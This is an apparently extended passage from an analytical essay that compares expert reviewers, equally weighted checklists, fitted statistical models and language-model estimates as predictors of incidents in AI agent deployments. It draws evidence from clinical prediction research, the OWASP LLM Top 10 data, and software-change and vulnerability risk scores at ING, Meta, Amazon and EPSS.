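Psychologists and doctors differ more in their conclusions than in their results, partly because they treat ties differently. Psychologists tend to count a tie as a success for the formula, which is cheaper and more consistent than an expert. In medicine, a doctor is already at the bedside, so a rule that only matches the doctor's judgment adds little. About half of the studies in the analysis by Grove and colleagues had no clear winner, and the two methods missed similar shares of cases in most of the comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected.

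The two groups of researchers also measured different things. A correlation measures how well all cases are ranked, while the medical studies looked at yes/no decisions. A cautious doctor who sends nearly everyone for a scan will miss fewer cases than a rule with a higher threshold, even if the two rank patients equally well. Sanders and colleagues thought that different thresholds probably explained much of what they found. For agents, this is another reason to compare a reviewer and a tally when both flag the same number of deployments.

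Access to information is another likely cause. Dawes limited his claim to cases where the judge and the formula use the same codable facts. An emergency doctor examining a patient can notice pallor, confusion or an odd gait that a three-item score omits. Extra information is not enough by itself, since the experts studied by Kuncel and colleagues often had more of it and still predicted less accurately than the formulas. It probably helps most when the expert directly observes the thing that might go wrong.

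Doctors also get better feedback. A doctor who suspects a fracture sees the X-ray within hours, while an admissions officer waits years to see how admitted students do and never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Dawes adds that a judgement can make itself come true. He credits Einhorn with the example of a waiter who expects certain diners to tip badly, serves them carelessly and gets a poor tip. Agent reviewers may have the reverse problem, because the safeguards they add to a deployment they distrust can prevent the failure they expected. If it then runs for a year without trouble, they cannot tell whether the safeguards prevented an incident or were unnecessary.

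How well a tally would compete therefore depends on what the reviewer does. Someone who reads a form about the refund agent and gives an overall impression works much like an admissions committee, and the evidence suggests that adding up the answers would do at least as well. A security tester who spends two days sending the agent forged complaints is more like a doctor examining a patient, because the tester gets information that the eight items don't contain. Unlike doctors, though, reviewers of agents rarely get steady feedback on whether they were right.

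### A decisive fact missing from the list

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, because he goes every week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Psychologists now use the term *broken leg* for any fact that settles a case but is so rare that nobody put it in the formula.

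The careful version of the refund agent, which scores three against a threshold of five, could easily have one. Suppose an expert notices that the agent pays each refund into whatever bank account is given in the email, and that the employee who approves refunds sees the amount but not the account. A thief who knows about a genuine complaint could write in and divert the money. The employee would approve the payment, and nobody would have a reason to cancel it during the day it spends in the payment queue. The expert would be right to flag this deployment regardless of its tally.

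The objection shows that experts can beat a tally, but not that they do so on average. A broken leg is obvious, but most oddities a reviewer notices are ambiguous, and a reviewer who reacts to all of them will raise many false alarms. The lens-model studies suggest that in hiring and diagnosis, the false alarms roughly offset the good catches.

Experts may compare better with a checklist when they review agents than when they assess job applicants or students. A single flaw in a payment screen can cause a loss, while a single fact seldom decides how a student's degree turns out. Critics of formulas also often say that an expert can adapt when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of managers' jobs have stayed much the same for decades, but agents' tools and the attacks on them change faster than the jobs in the hiring studies. Their other reply applies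 better to agents. They say that an expert who sees that circumstances have changed can revise the formula and go on using it. The retailer could add an item on whether an outsider can choose where money goes, and every later review would then check for that flaw.

### Structured judgement and limited overrides

One compromise is *structured judgement*, in which the reviewer must answer every item before giving an overall view, so nobody forgets to ask about the approval step. But the Hodgkin's doctors also coded the features before rating severity, and their ratings still failed. Structure improves the collection of facts, which experts were already good at, but reviewers still have to combine those facts in their heads.

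The company could instead use a formula to combine the expert's overall rating with the tally. Suppose the tally correlates .33 with incidents and the expert's rating .25. If the two correlate .50 with each other, their equally weighted sum correlates about .33 with incidents, so the expert adds almost nothing. If they correlate only .20, the sum reaches about .37. The expert's rating adds more when it rests on different evidence, which is a good reason to have reviewers record it before they see the tally.

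Another option is to let reviewers override the tally in a limited number of cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, the tally flagged 220 and caught 30 of the 50 that had an incident. A reviewer who clears 20 flagged deployments and flags 20 others keeps the workload the same. If the reviewer chose them at random, about 2.7 of the cleared deployments would go on to have an incident, compared with about 0.5 of the newly flagged ones, for a net loss of about two catches. Reviewers must therefore choose exceptions better than chance to catch as many incidents as the tally alone.

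Overrides that only add flags are safer than those that remove them. If an incident costs as much as 20 deeper reviews, and a deeper review always prevents it, an extra flag is worthwhile on average if the reviewer is right more than once in 20 times. Removing flags is risky because a team that wants its agent approved has an incentive to give the reviewer reassuring facts. Dawes made a related point about fairness in admissions. A committee that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent must turn away someone with a higher score, who might have had an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked.

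Whatever the policy, the company should record each override and the reason for it before launch, and later compare incident rates between the overridden cases and the rest. Dawes recommended that clinicians keep such records of their own predictions, because people remember their successes, especially the ones that defied a formula. He had seen a hospital in Ann Arbor drop a psychiatric formula because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no clinician who had outperformed it. Twenty added flags might include three incidents one year and one the next, so a company would need several years of records, or records shared between companies, to know whether its reviewers' exceptions improved on the checklist.

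### Expert opinion against AI incident records

None of these studies involved AI agents. The largest comparison of expert opinion with records of AI failures comes from OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* covers software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most current agents. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says OWASP tested that expertise against thousands of real-world incidents for the 2026 edition.

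Wilson described the method to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. Of the records, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The final ranking gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the views of hundreds of practitioners.

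Votes and incidents agreed closely on two risks. Disclosure of sensitive information stayed in second place, and *excessive agency*, meaning that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. That is encouraging for the checklist, since several of its eight items, such as acting without approval and being able to change live data, concern what the agent may do by itself.

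Practitioners' votes and incident counts disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, which covers wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough to act on, finished seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that voters put it near the bottom while the incident data put it near the top.

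OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to good defences: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, just as a dangerous agent may have few incidents because its owner watches it closely. But a similar argument could excuse almost any fear that the data don't support. The low count might also mean that practitioners overestimate the danger, or that a leak caused by an injected instruction is recorded as a disclosure of sensitive information. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare well-defended systems with poorly defended ones, which an industry-wide total doesn't allow.

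The disagreement over misinformation is a bigger problem for the case for tallies, because Dawes's argument relies on experts to choose the right items. Here the experts ranked misinformation low, but it seems to be common, judging from the records. The refund agent's checklist may have the same gap. Six of its eight items concern permissions, data access and recovery, one concerns monitoring, and only the item on testing would catch an agent that confidently misreads the returns policy.

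OWASP's comparison still provides little evidence about whether experts or tallies can predict incidents. It ranks *types* of risk across the industry, whereas a reviewer has to rank *deployments*. Nobody scored the systems in advance, and the databases leave out the many systems that had no incident, so we can't calculate how much any feature raises the risk. Misinformation could cause a large share of all incidents and still be useless as a checklist item if every language model is about equally prone to it. Some of the vulnerability records may also describe demonstrated weaknesses that never harmed anyone. The votes also make up three-quarters of the final ranking, so it is not an independent test of the voters.

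## Tallies compared with fitted and complex models

OWASP's incident counts suggested that practitioners had underrated misinformation. A company with enough recorded incidents could rely less on its experts' judgment of what matters by fitting a model to past deployments and using their outcomes to set the weights. A complex model could also find items that are dangerous only in combination, which a tally may miss. Whether such a model predicts better depends heavily on how many incidents it is trained on.

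### What fitted models learn by chance

Suppose a company has scored 120 deployments on eight items, which form 28 pairs, and six of the deployments had an incident. Suppose also that both items in each pair are present in 12 deployments, and that no pair is related to incidents. By luck, one pair may turn up in three of the six failing deployments, which gives an incident rate of 25% with the pair and 3% without it. The chance that at least one of the 28 pairs shows a gap this large is roughly one in four. A complex model could use that pair as a strong warning sign and keep flagging new deployments that have it. This error can't occur with a tally, because its weights are fixed.

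*Optimism* is the statistical term for how much a model's AUC on the data used to fit it exceeds its AUC on new cases. It tends to be larger when there are fewer *events per variable*, which is the number of cases with the outcome divided by the number of inputs. The company above has six incidents and eight items, or 0.75 events per variable.

van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, measured how many events different methods need. They took records of patients with head and neck cancer, serious brain injury and minor head injury, copied each set 6 to 20 times to make large artificial ones, and generated outcomes from known models. They then fitted five methods to samples of increasing size and tested them on the half of the data they had held back. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, reached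 a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Neural networks, support vector machines and random forests, which average many decision trees, could still have optimism above .01 at more than 200.

For eight items and a 5% base rate, 50 incidents per item would take 8,000 deployments, and 200 would take 32,000.

The random forests predicted new cases about as well as logistic regression, even though they looked far better on the data used to fit them, so high optimism does not always mean poor predictions. The copying may have helped them, since copies of one patient's record could end up in both halves of the data. For a company, the practical danger is trusting the AUC that a complex model achieves on the company's own past deployments.

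### Machine learning against regression

Medical researchers have often fitted conventional and machine learning models to the same patients. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 such studies. According to *Empirical analyses and simulations showed that different machine and statistical learning methods*, they found that the two kinds of model discriminated equally well on average in comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning tended to look better where the risk of bias was high. Bias can arise when the two kinds of model use different predictors, and *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* rated three of its 12 studies as high-risk for this reason.

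Flexible methods sometimes predict better. Couronné and colleagues fitted random forests and logistic regression to 243 data sets, and the forests' AUC was .041 higher on average. Newer medical reviews are mixed. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, which covers stroke patients, gives a mean AUC of .83 for regression and .81 for machine learning. The machine-learning models ranged from .65 to .98, compared with .78 to .87 for regression, so choosing one was riskier. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* found that machine learning did better after stomach surgery, with an AUC of .846 compared with .775, but the higher figure came from only two studies and the difference could be due to chance.

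Ties in small studies are also weak evidence. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, boosted trees scored .885 and logistic regression .881 on 78 patients. The study could reliably detect only differences of about .031 or more, so it could not have shown whether one method was slightly better.

These reviews don't test tallies directly, because logistic regression still estimates a weight for every input. They do suggest that the extra flexibility of machine learning often adds little in medicine. It might add more for agents, if many of their failures depend on combinations of features.

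### Learning a checklist from data

People can also use data to choose the items while still counting each item as one point. Scoring of this kind goes back at least to Ernest Burgess's 1928 work on parole. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (Zhang, Ustun and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that selects M yes/no rules from a large set of candidates, chooses a threshold N, and flags any case in which at least N of the rules are true. It searches for the rules and threshold that make the fewest mistakes on past cases, and calculates how much better any other checklist could possibly do.

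One of their checklists predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It flags patients who meet at least three of six criteria: an admission in the past year, 14 or more bed days, a stay of eight days or longer, chronic or uncontrolled pain, mood problems in the past five years, and substance abuse in the past month.

Zhang and colleagues compared these checklists with a simpler kind, made by fitting a logistic regression, keeping the items it selects and counting each as one point. Neither kind could have more than eight items, while full logistic regression and boosted trees could use every variable. The table gives the percentage of new cases each method got wrong, after the researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be wrong half the time.

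| Outcome | Patients | Simple checklist | Learned checklist | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD diagnosis | 594 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock | 8,815 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Death with kidney failure | 1,722 | 37.9 | 33.8 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| Death in hospital | 21,139 | 33.8 | 29.2 | 25.0 | 28.0 |
| PTSD diagnosis | 873 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
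| Return to hospital | 9,766 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 16.1 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 |

The learned checklist came within about one percentage point of logistic regression, or beat it, on five of the seven tasks. It did clearly worse than logistic regression on hospital deaths and kidney failure, where boosted trees beat both. The PTSD result is less impressive than it looks, because that diagnosis is based on counting answers to the same questionnaire.

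Boosted trees beat logistic regression on only two tasks, and their errors show overfitting. In predicting returns to hospital, they were wrong on 13.9% of the cases used to fit them and 36.6% of new ones. The learned checklist's error rate was nearly the same on both, at 33.1% and 33.9%.

The cut-off point chosen for each item can greatly affect a checklist's accuracy. When the researchers split every ADHD measurement at its median, the simple checklist had an error rate of 16.0%. With a choice of four cut-off points, the rate was 1.4%. The change was much smaller on most other tasks, and on kidney failure the error rate rose. For the refund agent, the equivalent choice would be how much money it must be able to send before the item scores a point.

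Counting items also did better than raising an alarm whenever any single item was checked. Zhang and colleagues' checklists with a threshold of one made more errors than the best checklists on all seven tasks. For heart disease, the error rate was 29.1% with a threshold of one and 16.7% with the best checklist.

### Rules proposed by a language model

Zhang's program can choose only among the candidate rules that people give it. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) used a language model to write the candidates. Their system, AgentScore, scores patients, not AI agents.

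The language model receives a description of the task and summary statistics, but no individual records. It proposes rules such as a high heart rate relative to blood pressure. An ordinary program then tests each rule on patient data and keeps it only if it reaches an AUC of at least .60 on its own and doesn't largely duplicate a rule already kept. A second language-model check removes rules that make no medical sense. A third step assembles up to six of the remaining rules, worth one point each, and revises the list as the program measures how well the list predicts. The program also sets the threshold.

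Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared the resulting checklists with other methods on eight hospital tasks, such as predicting deaths, long stays and kidney injury.

| Method | How it weights items | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A sequence of yes/no branches | .73 |
| Logistic regression | Fitted weights | .72 |
| AutoScore | Unequal points | .72 |
| AgentScore | One point each | .71 |
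| FasterRisk | −1, 0 or +1 | .68 |
| RiskSLIM | −1, 0 or +1 | .66 |
| Zhang's learned checklist | One point each | .62 |

AgentScore's checklists scored only .01 below logistic regression, even though they had at most six rules and no fitted weights. However, the rules included ratios and combinations that the regression did not receive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal weighting. FasterRisk and RiskSLIM scored lower, but the researchers had restricted them to smaller whole-number weights than they normally allow, to make the methods comparable, so their scores are not evidence against unequal weights. The comparison also left out large black-box models such as neural networks, which Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues don't expect checklists to beat consistently.

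Testing the rules mattered much more than weighting them. When a language model wrote the checklist without the testing and feedback, the mean AUC fell from .71 to .59, which removed more than half of the checklist's advantage over guessing. Keeping the tests but dropping the later revisions lowered the mean AUC by only .02.

How the rules were combined may also matter. Starting from AgentScore's pool of tested rules, FasterRisk scored .69, Zhang's method .65, and a method that adds rules one at a time .53. The last figure probably exaggerates the difference, because the one-at-a-time method probably failed to produce a usable checklist on three tasks. It scored exactly .50 on each of them with no variation between runs, although every rule in the pool should have scored higher than that on its own.

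A tally can also handle some interactions by giving a single point for a combination of features. One AgentScore checklist gives a point only if a patient came through the emergency department *and* had a high level of urea in the blood. A checklist for agents could include one item for deployments that do all three of the following: read outsiders' content, have access to private data and can send information out. This relaxes the additivity condition, but only for combinations that somebody has thought of.

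The researchers ran two external validations, which test a finished score, unchanged, on cases from another place or time. A checklist for deaths in intensive care, built at one hospital, had an AUC of .738 at another. It beat SOFA and SAPS-I, two established scores, but Zhang's method did slightly better at .759. A checklist for deaths from cystic fibrosis, built on British patients, had a weak AUC of .601 on Canadian ones. It still did better than the existing guidelines for lung transplants and much better than Zhang's method, which at .454 was worse than guessing. The share of patients who died was 4.9% in the British data and 32.0% in the Canadian data, so the two registries may not have measured quite the same outcome.

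For agents, these results weaken the advice to simply choose sensible items and add them up. Weighting items equally made predictions only slightly worse here, but plausible items that nobody had tested predicted poorly. A language model produced those untested items, and a panel of experienced reviewers might have chosen better ones. But the judgments of OWASP's voters also didn't match the incident records for some risks.

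A single company would struggle to copy AgentScore's tests. Even the smallest of the eight hospital tasks used records of 8,245 patients, of whom about 3,700 had the outcome. If a company with six incidents applied the same minimum AUC of .60 to an item that half of its sound deployments have, the item would pass only if at least five of the six failing deployments had it too. This test would accept a useless item about one time in nine and reject a good item, one that nearly quadruples the risk of failure, about one time in three. Testing items therefore requires shared records too, although probably fewer than a complex model would need.

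### Asking a language model to estimate the risk

A company could instead give a language model the design documents for a deployment and ask how likely an incident is. Like a tally, this method needs no data on past incidents. The model might also identify a risk that no checklist item covers, as an expert could, such as the refund agent paying into any bank account given in an email. No published study appears to have recorded such estimates for real agent deployments before launch and then checked which deployments had incidents.

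The closest test is *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026). *LITMUS* rewrote 200 past AI incidents as descriptions of systems that had not yet failed, and asked whether the type of risk behind each incident applied. It also included 120 invented pairs of a system and an irrelevant risk, such as a system that changes lanes according to sensor readings and the risk of unfair discrimination. The language model GPT-OSS-120B recognised the risk in 199 of the 200 real cases, but also reported a risk in 32 of the 120 irrelevant pairs. The false alarms rose to 55 when the claim was phrased negatively, as "is not a risk", so the model's scoring was not consistent across wordings.

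LITMUS, the researchers' own system, first searches for published evidence for and against each risk. With the negative wording, it raised only 11 false alarms but missed 23 real risks. One of its mistakes involved Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying division after inaccurate price predictions. LITMUS found papers describing accurate house-price models and ruled out poor performance as a risk.

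Both systems had an easier task than a reviewer would, because deciding whether discrimination is relevant to a lane-changing system is simpler than deciding which of two similar refund agents will lose money. The incidents were also public, so some of them may have been in GPT-OSS-120B's training data.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranked 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a new product. A language model judge rated its suggestions above a generic baseline's in 86.2% of comparisons, and 21 people tried the tool. Neither test shows whether the products later caused the suggested harms.

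Medicine has better tests of prediction from records, but their results are mixed. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a language model that saw no labelled cases predicted cancer deaths about as well as text classifiers trained on 264 to 1,733 records. Adding similar past patients to the prompt made it less accurate than those classifiers. Showing a reviewing model similar past incidents might therefore help less than expected.

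Language models have done worse on hospital measurements. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tried five ways of prompting six models, and none beat traditional machine learning on any of seven outcomes. In *TRIAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 without special training did far worse than a specialised neural network, and another model without such training had a mean calibration error of about 24 percentage points. An error that large would make its probabilities useless for an outcome with a 5% base rate. These results may understate how well a current model could do on design documents, because the models tested are well behind the best ones available in late 2026 and design documents are more like written records than tables of blood tests.

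Training on past outcomes can help. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that language models trained on earlier code changes at Meta caught 1.05 to 1.52 times as many changes that led to severe faults as the company's logistic regression did. Few companies have a comparable history of agent incidents to train on.

Ordinary task failures are much more common than incidents, so they are easier to study. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUC of .841 for predicting whether an agent would solve a coding problem, using only facts about the problem available before the agent started. Some agent failures are therefore quite predictable, but an unsolved coding problem usually harms nobody.

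A language model could also answer the checklist's items, and the answers could then simply be added up. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup and Silyutin, 2026) describes a similar approach at Amazon Prime Video, where language models extracted features from code changes for a risk predictor. The choice of features still mattered, since code complexity was a much better signal than the number of lines changed. For the refund agent, a model could read the permission settings and test reports, propose an answer to each of the eight items and cite its evidence. An employee could check those answers much more easily than a single estimate that the deployment has a 7% chance of an incident.

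## How risk scores for software changes and vulnerabilities have performed

Companies have far more experience scoring the risk of ordinary software changes, such as new features, security patches and server replacements, than scoring the risk of agents. Engineers estimate a change's risk before it goes live and can check afterwards whether it caused an incident. Security teams do much the same with *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. These records are the closest thing to a real test of scoring agents before launch.

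### A bank's rules against three models

ING, a Dutch bank with over 15,000 engineers, calculates a risk score for each planned change. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with machine learning on about 175,000 changes from November 2022 to October 2023. About 2.4% of the changes caused a serious incident (one in the top two of ING's five priority levels).

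The bank's score runs from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counts as high risk. Some of its rules concern how likely the change is to fail, such as how many services it affects and how complex it is. Others concern how much damage a failure would do, such as whether the system can recover. The three rival models, XGBoost, LightGBM and HGBC, were boosted trees that also used the engineers' written description of the change, the component it affected and the team responsible. The researchers trained the models on the first eight months of data, used the next two months to choose a threshold for each, and tested them on the last two, which had about 30,000 changes.

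| Score | AUC | Precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ING's rules | .55 | .04 | .56 |
| XGBoost | .71 | .05 | .89 |
| LightGBM | .67 | .02 | .91 |
| HGBC | .61 | .02 | .86 |
| LightGBM with team records | .60 | .04 | .93 |
| Flagging nothing | .50 | None | .98 |

The last row is not from the study. It gives the result for a reviewer who approves every change.

All three models ranked changes better than the rules, which did barely better than guessing. Precision was poor throughout, with 95 to 98 of every 100 flagged changes causing no serious incident. Adding the team's past record of changes and incidents seemed to lower LightGBM's AUC, but only about half the changes had the necessary data, so the two LightGBM rows cover different sets of changes.

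### Why weighted recall is misleading here

Kapel and colleagues chose LightGBM as the best model, although XGBoost had the higher AUC, because they relied mainly on weighted recall and a related measure. *Recall* usually means the share of failing cases that a score catches. Weighted recall also includes the sound cases:

weighted recall = (share of changes that fail × share of those flagged) + (share that are sound × share of those not flagged)

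This is accuracy, so approving everything scores well when failures are rare. Flagging nothing would score .024 × 0 + .976 × 1, or about .98, which is higher than any of the models scored. The researchers also weighted incidents from 3 to 5 by severity. If those weights entered this calculation, flagging nothing would still score about .89 to .93. The models' scores of .86 to .93 therefore don't show that they catch incidents. Kapel and colleagues' own formula also doesn't support their reading of the rules' .56 as the share of relevant cases identified.

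Weighted F2, a related measure that combines precision and recall, has the same problem. A model that flagged nothing would score about .97, higher than the best model's .93.

We can estimate from accuracy and precision how many harmful changes each model caught. Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag raises accuracy and each false alarm lowers it. LightGBM's accuracy was .066 lower than if it had flagged nothing. At a precision of .02, each flag reduces the number of correctly classified changes by .96 on average, so the model must have flagged about 7% of changes. It caught only about 6% of the harmful ones, no better than picking the same number of changes at random. The same calculation suggests that XGBoost flagged about 10% of changes and caught about 20% of the harmful ones. These estimates assume that the test months had the same incident rate as the whole year and that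 the severity weights were left out.

The rules flagged about 45% of changes, which explains their low accuracy, and they probably caught more incidents than any of the models. Flagging that many changes at random would catch about 45% of incidents, so catching more incidents doesn't by itself make the rules a better score. The researchers set the models' thresholds to maximise weighted F2, which rewards flagging very little. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is a fairer way to compare how well the scores rank changes.

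### Why the bank's rules may have failed

The study shows that one expert score predicted badly. It provides little evidence about tallies in general, because ING keeps the rules' weights confidential and nobody tested an equally weighted version.

The choice of items may have been a bigger problem than their weights. Of the factors in the bank's rules, only the system's availability rating appeared among LightGBM's 15 most influential inputs. The description of the change mattered most, followed by the component and the teams involved. But some of what the model learned may have been accidental, because the quarter of the year was also influential even though the training data included nothing from July to September.

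ING's score also combined the chance of failure with the potential damage, so a change to a critical payment system might deserve a high score even if it is unlikely to go wrong. The refund agent's checklist mixes the two in the same way.

Finally, the people approving changes saw the score before deciding. They probably scrutinized a change that scored 80 more closely than one that scored 20, and some risky changes may never have gone live. As with safeguards on a distrusted agent, this scrutiny may have prevented some of the predicted incidents and made the score look less accurate. The models had an advantage here because they learned from outcomes that followed these checks.

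### Release models at Meta and Amazon

Meta holds back risky code changes at times when a failure would be especially damaging, such as weekends and Black Friday. Release engineers originally decided which changes to hold back. Experts later listed parts of the code that nobody should touch, but the list needed constant updating and also blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a listed file. Meta replaced it with a logistic regression that uses about a dozen predictors chosen from nearly 100. The predictors include whether a file has been involved in a severe fault before and how many changes the author has made.

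The language models described earlier caught up to 1.52 times as many harmful changes as this regression. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, the training data covered 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused severe faults. The test used 181,052 later changes with 305 severe faults. The table shows the percentage of faults each model would have caught by holding back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes.

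| Model | 5% held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Logistic regression | 18.7 | 27.9 | 84.6 |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5 | 23.6 | 68.9 |
| iDiffLlama with a separate classifier | 12.1 | 22.6 | 75.7 |
| iDiffLlama retrained on past faults | 26.2 | 42.3 | 88.5 |

With 10% of changes held back, the regression would have caught about 85 faults and the retrained iDiffLlama about 129. With half held back, the difference falls to about 12 faults, which could partly be due to chance. Even with the best model, only about 1 in 140 of the changes held back at the 10% level would have caused a severe fault. Holding changes back can still be worthwhile if most of them only have to wait until Monday.

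Complexity alone didn't help, since two of the language models did worse than the regression at every level. The successful language model was trained on millions of earlier documents and code changes before Meta retrained it on past faults. Its input also included the code itself, while the regression used only facts about the change, its files and its author. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from a more flexible model and how much from better information.

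iDiffLlama also did well in another part of Meta, where it caught 39.4% of 160 severe faults with 10% of changes held back. That organisation's own regression caught 26.3%. This is a useful external test, although both groups belong to the same company.

Amazon's results favour complex models much more strongly. Kurup, Silyutin and colleagues studied 2,980 software changes at Prime Video, of which 149 had caused incidents. Boosted trees caught 79% of the harmful changes with 93% precision, while logistic regression caught 20% with 12% precision. The gap was similarly large on a public collection of 22,300 changes to Apache software.

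The Prime Video figures are probably too optimistic. The model had 28 inputs and about five incidents per input, whereas flexible methods can need more than 200 per input. Kurup and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly training on nine-tenths of the changes and testing on the rest, so a model could learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting. Related changes to the same code might also appear in both the training and test data. They left testing on later changes to future work.

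### Four questions that beat standard models

Simple rules did better in a study of software defects. *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2018) tested *fast-and-frugal trees*, which classify code using a few yes/no questions in a fixed order. Unlike an item in a tally, a single answer can determine the prediction. In one tree, any piece of code with few connections to the rest of the program was immediately predicted to be free of defects, and only the remaining code went through further questions.

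The researchers trained four-question trees on earlier releases of ten Java programs and predicted which parts of the next release would have defects. They compared the trees with logistic regression, naive Bayes, a clustering method and a support vector machine. With very few exceptions, the trees balanced defects caught against false alarms better, and inspectors could find defects by reading less code. In a second test, the trees came first or tied for first in 43 of 56 predictions of how long software issues would stay open.

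The comparison gave the trees an important advantage. For each program, the researchers built 16 trees and kept the one that did best on the measure later used in the test, but they didn't tune the other methods to that measure. They also didn't try boosted trees. The share of defective code ranged from 2% to 99% across the ten programs, so several of the tests were very different from a search for rare incidents.

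Chen and colleagues' examples also show that it can be hard to learn from limited data whether an item indicates higher or lower risk. For log4j, a program with only 244 training cases, one candidate tree classified code with few connections as not defective, while another classified it as defective. Testing helped the researchers choose between the trees, but a reviewer with only six incidents could easily make the wrong choice.

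### Security practices and reported vulnerabilities

Of the scores in this section, OpenSSF Scorecard is the most like a checklist. This automated tool checks open-source projects for up to 18 security practices, such as reviewing code before accepting it, and scores each practice from 0 to 10. The total is a weighted average, with practices classed as critical counting four times as much as low-risk ones. One would expect projects with higher totals to have fewer vulnerabilities.

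Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, studied 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages and found that those with higher total scores for security practices tended to have more vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability more per point. The relationship was weak, with the total score explaining 4% of the variation between packages. Models that used the individual practices explained at most 12%.

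Good security practices are unlikely to cause vulnerabilities, so popularity may explain why high scores and many reported flaws go together. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year. Researchers and attackers probably look harder for flaws in popular software, and its developers may also be more careful. The study included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it couldn't test whether Scorecard can distinguish them from packages with no reported vulnerabilities.

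A larger study seems to reverse the result. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) examined 146,951 JavaScript packages. Those with above-average totals had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than others of similar age, size and popularity, against an overall average of 16.4.

However, the count of vulnerabilities came from one of Scorecard's own checks, and the study doesn't report that the researchers removed this check from the total score. Including it could have a large effect. Under the 2022 study's weights, a typical package with ten or more open vulnerabilities would lose about 1.3 points from this check alone, and 90% of packages had totals of 3.6 or less. The score may therefore have appeared to predict vulnerabilities partly because they were already included in it.

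The direction of the association also depended on the outcome measured. Zahan and Williams found that projects with stronger code review had more open vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find more of them. The five most influential practices were all associated with *slower* replacement of vulnerable components. On an agent checklist, "has a named person watching it" could similarly be associated with more reported incidents, because someone is there to notice them.

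### Severity scores and actual attacks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on features of the flaw and the harm it could do. Many security teams first fix everything rated 7 or higher, in effect using severity to predict which flaws attackers will exploit.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that probability directly. For the first version, the developers fitted a regression to past cases and turned the weights into a score that people could calculate in a spreadsheet, as *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) explains. That version predicted exploitation within a year of a flaw's disclosure. Later versions use machine learning and predict exploitation within the next 30 days.

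*Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compared the two approaches on about 239,000 vulnerabilities, using thresholds that caught roughly the same share of the exploited ones.

| Rule | Share of all vulnerabilities flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | 47% |

The CVSS rule caught 74.6% of exploited vulnerabilities but flagged half of all vulnerabilities. Its AUC is about .62 when calculated, as for the invented tally earlier, only from whether each vulnerability was flagged. A team using EPSS could catch about as many exploited vulnerabilities with roughly an eighth of the work.

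The current version, released in June 2026, is better still. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives version 5 a score of .633 on the company's measure of ranking, up from .514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about .025 and a perfect one would score 1. Empirical Security runs EPSS and Jacobs helped to create it, so all these figures come from the system's makers. FIRST, the security association that publishes the scores, doesn't release the model or its data, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). But outsiders can download the daily scores and compare them with their own records of attacks.

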